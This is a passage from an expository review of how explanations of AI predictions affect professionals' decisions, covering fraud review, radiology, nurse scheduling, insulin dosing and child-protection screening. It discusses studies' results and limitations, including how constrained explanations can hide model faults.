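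A different fraud rate alone could have changed the conclusion of the first experiment. The analysts approved most orders in every condition, as they would at work, so they missed most of the fraud. If 15% of the orders had been fraudulent instead of 50%, and the analysts had made each kind of error at the same rate as before, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with the score and an explanation. Explanations would then have looked slightly better than the details alone instead of slightly worse.

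### Measuring money instead of accuracy

Accuracy is a poor measure of this job. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose:

$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{0.8\,B + 3\,M}{4\,G}$$

*B* is the value of the genuine orders that analysts blocked, *M* is the value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and *G* is the value of all genuine orders. A genuine order counts at four times its value because the customer is likely to spend another three times that amount in later years. Blocking it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Missed fraud costs three times the order's value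 because it brings fees and attracts more fraud. The weights are based on the retailer's data and the analysts' advice, and some are rough guesses.

Suppose 100 orders are worth 100 dollars each and 15 are fraudulent:

| | Genuine orders blocked | Fraudulent orders approved | Accuracy | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 10 | 8 | 82% | 9.4% |
| Analyst B | 2 | 10 | 88% | 9.3% |
| Approving everything | 0 | 15 | 85% | 13.2% |

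Analyst B is six points more accurate than Analyst A but saves the retailer almost nothing. Similarly, the score raised the real analysts' accuracy by nearly six points, mainly because they blocked fewer genuine orders, but the drop in lost revenue was small enough to be due to chance. None of the explanations reduced lost revenue further.

The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. The analysts rated the information as much worse when the factors were random or irrelevant, but their decisions hardly changed. Real explanations made them more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. One would expect people who really were more certain to pass fewer orders to senior colleagues, but the analysts did not pass on significantly fewer.

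In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that when an explanation made no sense, they stopped using the explanations and worked faster. Another carefully checked the explanations against the transaction. The analysts wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier orders and whether it matched their team's usual practice.

These results are the best evidence on explanations in fraud review, but they come from only three people, the retailer's entire team of analysts. The analysts saw SHAP first and the fake explanations last, so they may simply have become better at ignoring explanations. They also received no feedback, whereas at work they regularly learn which orders they got wrong and might gradually discover which factors to trust. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the options and the sample together, we can't tell which change mattered most.

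### Radiologists and unexplained results

Radiologists at a large American teaching hospital had the opposite problem, because they received AI results without any reasons. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched 40 radiologists in three departments diagnose more than 1,000 cases over ten months. In each department, radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI result, which usually differed from theirs.

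In breast imaging, each radiologist assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The AI marked suspicious places on the mammogram but did not indicate what was suspicious about them. Radiologists could not see why it had marked one speck of calcium and not others that looked identical. They usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them, and one radiologist said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

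Paediatric radiologists used an AI that estimated the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. The radiologists compare the X-ray with reference pictures for each year of age, but the AI gave ages to the month, such as "11 years 8 months". When it disagreed with them, they could only look at the same X-ray and pictures again, and they rarely changed their minds. They wondered whether the AI was relying on the wrist bones, which some of them gave little weight. A heat map could have helped answer that question, and the developers' method could produce one, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

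Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly used the AI results in their final diagnosis. When the AI marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring layers of the CT scan, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. Sometimes they added the spot to their report, and sometimes they recognised it as normal bone. This took extra time, but they thought it worthwhile, and one senior radiologist called the tool "mission-critical".

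Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference arose from how far the AI reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The kind of question probably mattered too. In lung scans, the hardest part was finding small nodules, and a radiologist could check a place once the AI had marked it. Fok and Weld favour this kind of help, which required no account of the AI's reasoning. In mammograms, the hardest part was deciding whether an abnormality was cancer, and a mark on the image did little to settle that.

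The study can't show whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss the AI, because the researchers did not have patients' long-term results. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back to check an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague later judged it harmless. The AI may have been right, but radiologists did not feel able to cancel a test just because a program had found nothing. Another radiologist said, "at the end of the day, you're still responsible."

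Published studies supported all three tools, but radiologists in two departments still made little use of them. This contradicts the view of a leader of AI research at the hospital, who thought that explanations were unnecessary if a tool performed well. However, Lebovitz and colleagues do not expect explanations alone to solve the problem. A breast radiologist has less than three minutes for each patient and would have to spend some of that time reading them.

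### Nurses who looked up the reasons for their shifts

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, describe a teaching hospital in Taiwan that scheduled 156 nurses by hand for the first half of 2023 and with AI for the second half. A model predicted how much work each nurse could take on, and a separate program, an optimiser, then assigned the shifts. Nurses could choose whether to open a SHAP explanation of their own results, and all had received an hour's training.

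Of the 156 nurses, 82 (53%) viewed explanations at least once in each scheduling cycle. Nurses who viewed them more often tended to be more satisfied. The correlation was 0.456, so how often nurses viewed explanations accounts statistically for about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction (0.456² ≈ 0.21).

The correlation does not show that explanations made nurses more satisfied. Satisfied nurses may have been more interested in the system, as Shia and colleagues acknowledge, or nurses who were comfortable with technology may have liked the system more and explored it more. Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 after the AI was introduced, but the schedules also improved. Nurses got the shifts they wanted more often, and inexperienced nurses no longer worked more than their share of nights. No group used the new schedules without explanations, so the study can't separate the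 effect of the explanations from the effect of better schedules.

The researchers also did not test whether nurses understood the explanations. In a survey, 122 nurses said that the explanations had helped them understand their shifts, but only 82 had viewed them regularly. The explanations described the model that predicted a nurse's workload, not the optimiser that weighed everyone's requests against one another. If a nurse got a Saturday night shift because three colleagues had asked for it off, her chart would not have shown that reason.

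These nurses were affected by the schedules but were not the professionals responsible for them. Their managers used the explanations differently, to answer complaints. One manager reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules and being able to show the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned a shift. All eight managers interviewed described explanations as a way to settle disputes, but the study did not check whether the explanations they showed gave the real reason for the shift.

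## Design trials: fitting explanations to what experts know

The fraud analysts and the nurses in Taiwan received lists of factors largely as a standard method had produced them. Other research teams design explanations around what professionals already know, the words they use and what they have time to check. The melanoma trial, for example, explained advice using dermatologists' own criteria. A study of insulin dosing goes furthest, because its designers changed how the software calculates an explanation as well as how it looks.

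### Explanations that have to follow clinical rules

He and colleagues developed a system that uses a neural network to recommend insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its average error was about 1.0 unit at Zhongshan Hospital and 1.1 units at two other hospitals. The team saw two problems with the usual ways of explaining such a network. Most methods treat each factor separately, although a glucose reading means little without the dose that came before it. They also sometimes give reasons that contradict medical knowledge.

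The Shapley Taylor index deals with the first problem by giving pairs of factors their own numbers. For factors *i* and *j*, the joint effect is

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T),$$

where *T* is a group of other factors and *v* is, as before, the model's average output when it has only the values in brackets. The method averages this quantity over the possible groups *T*. In the invented sepsis model from the first section, the output is 20 with no information, 40 with blood pressure alone, 30 with fever alone and 70 with both. The joint effect is 70 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 20. The explanation then lists +20 for blood pressure, +10 for fever, +20 for the combination and −6 for age, which still lead from the baseline of 20 to the score of 64. A doctor can now see that fever alone would have added only 10. The drawback is length, since 22 factors form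 231 pairs and the insulin system shows only ten items.

One patient's record illustrates the second problem. His insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would see this as a reason to give more insulin, but the first version of the explanation listed it as a reason to give less.

To prevent such items, He and colleagues changed the calculation. Like LIME, the program runs the network on many altered copies of the patient's record and looks for the contributions that best reproduce the network's outputs. The new version adds a penalty for breaking clinical rules:

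$$L(\alpha) = \text{misfit}(\alpha) + \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, C_k(\alpha)$$

Here *α* is the list of contributions, and the misfit is how far they are from reproducing the network's outputs. *C<sub>k</sub>* measures how badly the list breaks rule *k*, and *λ<sub>k</sub>* is the weight given to that violation. The program chooses the list with the lowest total.

There are five kinds of rule. Changes in glucose and changes in other diabetes drugs have to push the dose in the medically expected direction. The explanation should give more weight to glucose readings from the hours when the insulin acts, and little weight to missing records. The last rule covers combinations of glucose and insulin, such as the one in the patient's lunchtime record.

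Three board-certified experts graded the factor, direction and size of each item. The engineers turned the experts' objections into rules based on published guidelines, recalculated the explanations and sent them back for review. They repeated this process until the panel agreed that the results made medical sense.

Three endocrinologists then compared the first and final versions on 40 cases without knowing which was which. For each prediction, they also picked the three factors they considered most influential, so the researchers could measure the overlap with the explanation's top ten factors.

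| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' factors found in the top ten | 58.6% | 80.6% |
| Items with a relevant factor | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Items with a relevant factor and the right direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| Items with a relevant factor, the right direction and a suitable size | 52.5% | 74.3% |

The first version mostly listed sensible factors but often got their direction wrong. That mistake affected about 27% of items before the rules and 15% afterwards. Some improvement was almost certain, because the rules and the ratings rest on the same medical knowledge. About a quarter of the final items still had something wrong with them.

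### Eight clinicians and ten shuffled explanations

Next, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases. Four were juniors with one to three years' experience, and the four classed as seniors had only about four to six. All eight decided first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between stages, and nobody told them the cases were the same. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

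| | Average error in units | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The error fell significantly from the first row to the last, but not in either step alone. The recommended dose reduced it by 0.13 units and the explanation reduced it by another 0.12, so the explanation did no more than the bare advice. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice could account for part of the second reduction. Confidence had already risen significantly with the recommended dose, before the explanation was added. These results don't establish He and colleagues' suggestion that doctors may be unwilling to use a "black box" and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable.

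Accuracy improved significantly among the juniors but not among the seniors, while both groups became more confident. The seniors' extra confidence is useful only if they were too hesitant before. The study measured accuracy as agreement with specialists and did not measure whether the chosen doses would have controlled patients' glucose better.

The researchers also tested whether any explanation would help by showing clinicians false ones in ten cases. They shuffled the factors and contributions into new pairs, and experts removed any item that might have been true of an unusual patient. The recommended dose stayed the same, and the clinicians did not know that the explanations were false. These explanations helped less and in some cases did harm, especially among the juniors.

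This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations, unlike the fraud analysts, who did about as well with random factors. But ten cases is a small sample, and the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence. A clinician who chose the same dose but felt less sure of it would count as having benefited less, even though it is sensible to be less confident when an explanation makes no sense. The shuffled items were also meant to be implausible, whereas a real fault might produce a reason that sounds right. The test provides little evidence of how clinicians would respond to such a reason.

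### A sensible explanation of a faulty model

The rules apply to the explanation and don't change the dosing network, so if the network breaks a rule, the penalty can hide the fault.

Suppose an invented network wrongly recommends one unit less whenever glucose rises. A faithful explanation would give the rise a contribution of −1. Let *a* be the contribution that the screen shows, with a misfit of (*a* + 1)² and a penalty of *λa*² if *a* is negative. The total is lowest at

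$$a = -\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With no penalty the screen shows −1, with *λ* = 1 it shows −0.5, and with *λ* = 9 it shows −0.1, which may be too small to reach the top ten. The patient still gets one unit less than he should. The other contributions have to make up the difference, or the list no longer adds up to the recommended dose.

A rule that a raised white cell count must never lower the risk would likewise remove the puzzling entry from the sepsis screen's list of reassuring factors. The explanation would be more plausible but less faithful to the model, and doctors would have no reason to ask whether the model was flawed.

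The rules have a good defence in some cases. The program works from a limited number of altered records, and some factors nearly always change together, so several lists of contributions may fit the network about equally well. Choosing the one that makes medical sense then loses little faithfulness. The wrong sign in the lunchtime example could have come from the fitting rather than the network.

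He and colleagues do not separate the two possibilities. They fault SHAP for finding no significant link between age and dose, because doctors take age into account. But if the network ignored age, SHAP would be right to find no link. They did examine the network more directly by scrambling one factor at a time and measuring how much its predictions worsened. Earlier insulin doses were influential, which fits both the constrained explanations and the SHAP results they criticise. This test measures the importance of factors across all patients, so it cannot confirm the direction of a single item.

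Researchers could test this by reporting the misfit with and without the rules. If the rules barely raise it, the descriptions with and without them are about equally good. If the rules raise it a lot for some patients, the network is probably breaking a rule for those patients, and someone should review their cases. Developers could also build the rules into the network, so that its recommended dose cannot fall when glucose rises. A faithful explanation would then follow the rule without adjustment, though the network might become less accurate if the rule has exceptions.

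Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it could lead them to the right answer. That is a reason to leave some anomalies out of the explanations shown to busy doctors, but the people who maintain the system should still be able to see them, because they can compare thousands of cases and find out which anomalies are faults. A hospital that shows its doctors the constrained explanation should therefore at least store the unconstrained one.

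### Explanations in the profession's own words

A less drastic approach keeps the calculation but changes the language used to explain it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. In the 2025 study, they made decisions about written cases before and after seeing AI advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. Participants accepted the advice most readily when it included the clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings tended to rise with acceptance.

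Accepting advice is good only when the advice is right. The study's abstract doesn't report results for wrong advice separately, so its main finding could mean better decisions, more over-reliance, or both. The experiments with written rationales give some reason to worry about over-reliance. The correlation with trust doesn't resolve this uncertainty, since people may trust advice they were already inclined to accept.

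The benefit may also have come more from using sentences than from their clinical content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a method that removes one factor at a time, with medical students and members of the public as participants. Participants said they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether the explanation was a chart or text. A fair test of clinical language would therefore compare two texts of similar length, one in a doctor's terms and one in a programmer's.

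Small additions to an existing explanation can help readers. Some of the German heart specialists interviewed by Haas and colleagues asked for the SHAP chart to include the normal range of each blood value, so that they could see at a glance whether a value was unusual. In a survey by Khalid and colleagues, nine of the 12 cardiologists who rated the system's written reports said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. Like the blood-product study, however, this survey measured only acceptance.

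### Readable factors in child protection

Child-protection workers have more trouble with raw model output than doctors do, because many of the factors are database fields that nobody designed to be read. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model uses 461 factors to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 20, the risk that the county will remove a child from home within two years. Teams of screeners spend five to ten minutes on each referral, much of it listing "risk" and "protective" factors and weighing them against each other.

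The researchers built a SHAP display around this habit and revised it after trials with 12 data or social scientists and 13 screeners:

| Original display | Problem for screeners | Revised display |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" and "negative" contributions | A "positive" contribution means a higher risk, which is bad news | "Risk" and "protective" factors |
| More than 400 factors | Most had almost no effect | Ten factors, with the rest on request |
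| Child's age, plus a separate factor for each age group | One could matter greatly while another seemed irrelevant | A single age factor |
| "Child has siblings: False" | Hard to read quickly | "Child does not have siblings" |

These changes made the display more readable with little or no loss of faithfulness. SHAP contributions can be added together, so the program can replace several age factors with their sum. If the child's age contributes −0.2 and "under one year old" contributes +1.5, the display shows +1.3 for age, and the total stays the same. The clinical rules for insulin, however, can change the total effect that the reader sees.

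Some factors remained confusing even with better wording. One participant saw that two parents' missing birth dates had lowered the score considerably, and the participant "can't imagine" this was protective. The missing dates may have lowered the score because the county has few details about families it has rarely dealt with. Zytek and colleagues found that even a simple regression, which many researchers regard as self-explanatory, confused people if its factors had no clear meaning. They conclude that developers should consider readability when choosing a model's factors.

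Screeners found the list of contributions helpful in 92% of their case reviews. They valued a "sandbox" for changing factors in only 16%, and some worried that it could look like advice on what to change in a family's life. They never chose a ranking of factors across all cases. They also objected to a display of similar past cases, since their profession discourages judging one family by another. Sort order may also matter, because a list that starts with protective factors could leave a different impression from one that starts with risks.

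The scientists said the model influenced them "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. One scientist admitted having no idea what was going on in a case and deferring completely to the model. These are all opinions, and they can't be checked against outcomes because the families' data were synthetic, so no decision could turn out right or wrong. The screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that they agreed with it.

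### Similar images, published studies and competing hypotheses

Some designs give professionals material for checking the AI's advice instead of the model's reasons for it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tests a simple version. When the AI suggests a diagnosis for a chest X-ray, the system shows other X-rays already labeled with that diagnosis next to the patient's. A clinician who sees no resemblance has a reason to doubt the suggestion. The method improved clinicians' accuracy, especially among radiologists who were unsure of their own answer.

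That contrasts with the experiment in which 220 physicians did better with a box around the suspicious area than with a typical X-ray of the disease. The viewers' expertise may explain the difference, since comparing images is useful to someone who knows which resemblances matter. Even for specialists, the method is weak when an unusual case of pneumonia looks unlike every retrieved example, or when a different disease looks very similar to them.

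For decisions about treatment, a system could retrieve medical literature instead. A doctor advised to prescribe a drug could open a trial of it, see whether the patients resembled hers and read how they fared. This is similar to how the FDA's example program links a kidney treatment to a guideline, and it does not depend on the model's reasoning. But the five physicians in Israel were just as satisfied with a system that invented most of its references, so the papers have to come from a real database and the doctor has to open them. A search for studies that support the recommendation will also tend to find some even if the recommendation is wrong for the patient.

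The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a remedy for this one-sidedness in 2023. In his "evaluative AI", the professional considers several hypotheses and the system gives evidence for and against each, instead of starting with a recommendation. For a breathless patient, it might list the findings for and against heart failure, then do the same for pneumonia. The doctor has no single answer to accept, and she can ask about a diagnosis of her own. This takes more time, and it requires her to think of the right diagnosis or the system to suggest it. The system can also still steer her through the evidence it selects.

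Offering several answers does not by itself bring this benefit. In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, doctors followed wrong advice more often when they saw five possible diagnoses than when they saw one. Each diagnosis came with a justification but no evidence against it, so the format was closer to five recommendations than to Miller's proposal.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players agreed on an answer, looked at the answers and explanations of two AI systems, and then decided. When one system supported a team's wrong answer, the team rejected a correct alternative 64.5% of the time. A doctor who sees evidence for several diagnoses could likewise focus on the evidence that supports her own.

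Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, which players could check immediately. However, the features that earned players' trust, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a right answer, such as coherent reasoning. An evidence-based display could therefore win trust by looking well sourced. The players were experts at trivia, and a medical chart contains many more clues than a quiz question, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a hospital.

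### Accuracy on similar cases

Another design shows how far to trust the system on the present case, without giving reasons for its advice. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that medical software show its record on similar past cases. It cites a controlled study of 272 people in which stating the system's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

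*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same study, with the same number of participants (272) and the same five conditions. The participants were American adults recruited on Prolific, not clinicians, and they guessed from a short profile whether someone earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. After ten practice profiles, each person judged 40 more and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

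The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorts similar people into groups, and the screen shows how often the AI was right about that group, for example 82.5% of the time.

| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
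| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The ordinary confidence score helped at least as much as the record on similar people, which weakens the case for going beyond a confidence score. People shown either signal got about one more answer in 40 right than people shown only the AI's answer.

The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that the signals were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The next table shows how each signal changed the odds that people followed the AI, where 1 would mean the same odds as for people who saw only its answer:

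| Signal | AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People used both signals sensibly, so either signal misled them when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its record on similar cases were more likely to follow it than people who saw no signal. They followed it somewhat less than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance. These earlier results do not support Gurney and colleagues' claim that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

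Other experiments also favour simple probabilities, though none is conclusive. In a test with visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people recovered from 37.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its predicted probabilities, but only 16.2% when they saw explanations from a language model. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that confidence information helped people match their reliance to the AI's correctness, while a display of past performance did not necessarily help. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports that people often give more weight to the accuracy they observe than to the accuracy they are told about, which may explain why the "80%" label had so little effect.

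A record of the AI's accuracy on similar cases is also hard to compile for the patients who need it most. If the AI was right about 9 of 10 similar patients, its true accuracy for that group could be from about 56% to almost 100%. If it was right about 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses may have no close matches. If the software widens its search to find some, it will produce a reassuring accuracy figure based on patients who are not very similar.

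### Designs for novices and experts

Less experienced people usually gain more from an explanation that helps them reach an answer. Junior clinicians in the insulin study improved while senior clinicians did not, and non-specialists gained more than radiologists from annotated chest X-rays. Bad explanations also harm less experienced people most, as the shuffled reasons did in the insulin study.

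Explanations that help experts check the AI's advice seem to suit them better. Retrieved X-rays helped radiologists most, presumably because radiologists could tell meaningful similarities from superficial ones. Child-protection screeners treated a list of factors as one more point to discuss, while the scientists, who had nothing to compare it with, often deferred to the score.

Novices shouldn't be given the most persuasive format just because they benefit most on average. They need fuller reasons and some protection against wrong reasons, such as a supervisor who reviews the case or a system that has them enter their own judgement first. An expert may need only the two or three facts that could change her mind. The two groups can see different screens, and software could let people choose how much detail to open. But a junior doctor on a night shift may be the only person who reads the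 explanation, so a hospital can't assume that an expert will catch what the novice misses.

### One referral

A referral that Zytek and colleagues published with the names changed shows how these choices work in a sensitive case. A teacher reports that Abby, aged five, has come to school with a bruise on her arm and that she is often bruised. Abby says she fell off her bike. When the teacher asked her mother about it, the mother became aggressive. Suppose, as an invented continuation, that the model gives Abby a reassuring score of 5 out of 20. The first column of numbers is a faithful explanation. The second follows a rule, like the one in the insulin system, against giving weight to missing records:

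| | Faithful explanation | Explanation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 10 | 10 |
| Child is five years old | +2 | +2 |
| Few earlier referrals | −3 | −7 |
| No birth date on record for either parent | −4 | 0 |
| Abby's score | 5 | 5 |

The readers are a team of screeners who have a few minutes and know a lot about families but little about statistics. The second list would look better to them, because few earlier referrals are a sensible reason for a low score. But it would hide that the score depends on two empty database fields, without which Abby would score 9. A county that has rarely dealt with a family often lacks its details, so few referrals and empty fields tend to occur together, which is why the rule can so easily move credit from one to the other.

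The team can check the parents' birth dates, though not whether the county will remove Abby from home in the next two years. The dates may be missing because a clerk left them out or because the family has just moved from another county, where there could be a long history of referrals. The display should keep the item, state it in plain words ("no birth date on record for either parent") and put it under a heading such as "missing information" instead of "protective factors". It should still show that the missing dates lowered the score by 4 points.

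A wrong factor that lowers the score may leave a child in danger, while one that raises it may lead to an investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong, which can cause lasting distress. Such investigations are common even without a faulty model. US agencies investigated 56% of referrals in 2018 and found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of those cases. A rule that removes only factors that implausibly lower the score, or only those that implausibly raise it, would protect against just one of these errors.

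Several other designs suit Abby's case less well. Screeners object to comparisons with similar families. A record of the model's accuracy on such families would also be hard to interpret, because the county itself decides on removals and may never learn what happened to children it did not investigate. Listing the evidence for and against two hypotheses, accident and abuse, fits the team's usual discussion better. The bruise and the bike would appear under both hypotheses until someone finds out whether the injury matches the fall.

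Much of that evidence is not in the model. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2025) recommends looking for information that only the human or only the AI has. Here the team has the teacher's account of frequent bruises and of the mother's reaction, while the model has years of county records. An experienced screener might discount a low score because of that account alone. A new screener might not dare to, and the line about the birth dates matters more for her. It gives her a specific reason to question the score and something to look up before the team decides.
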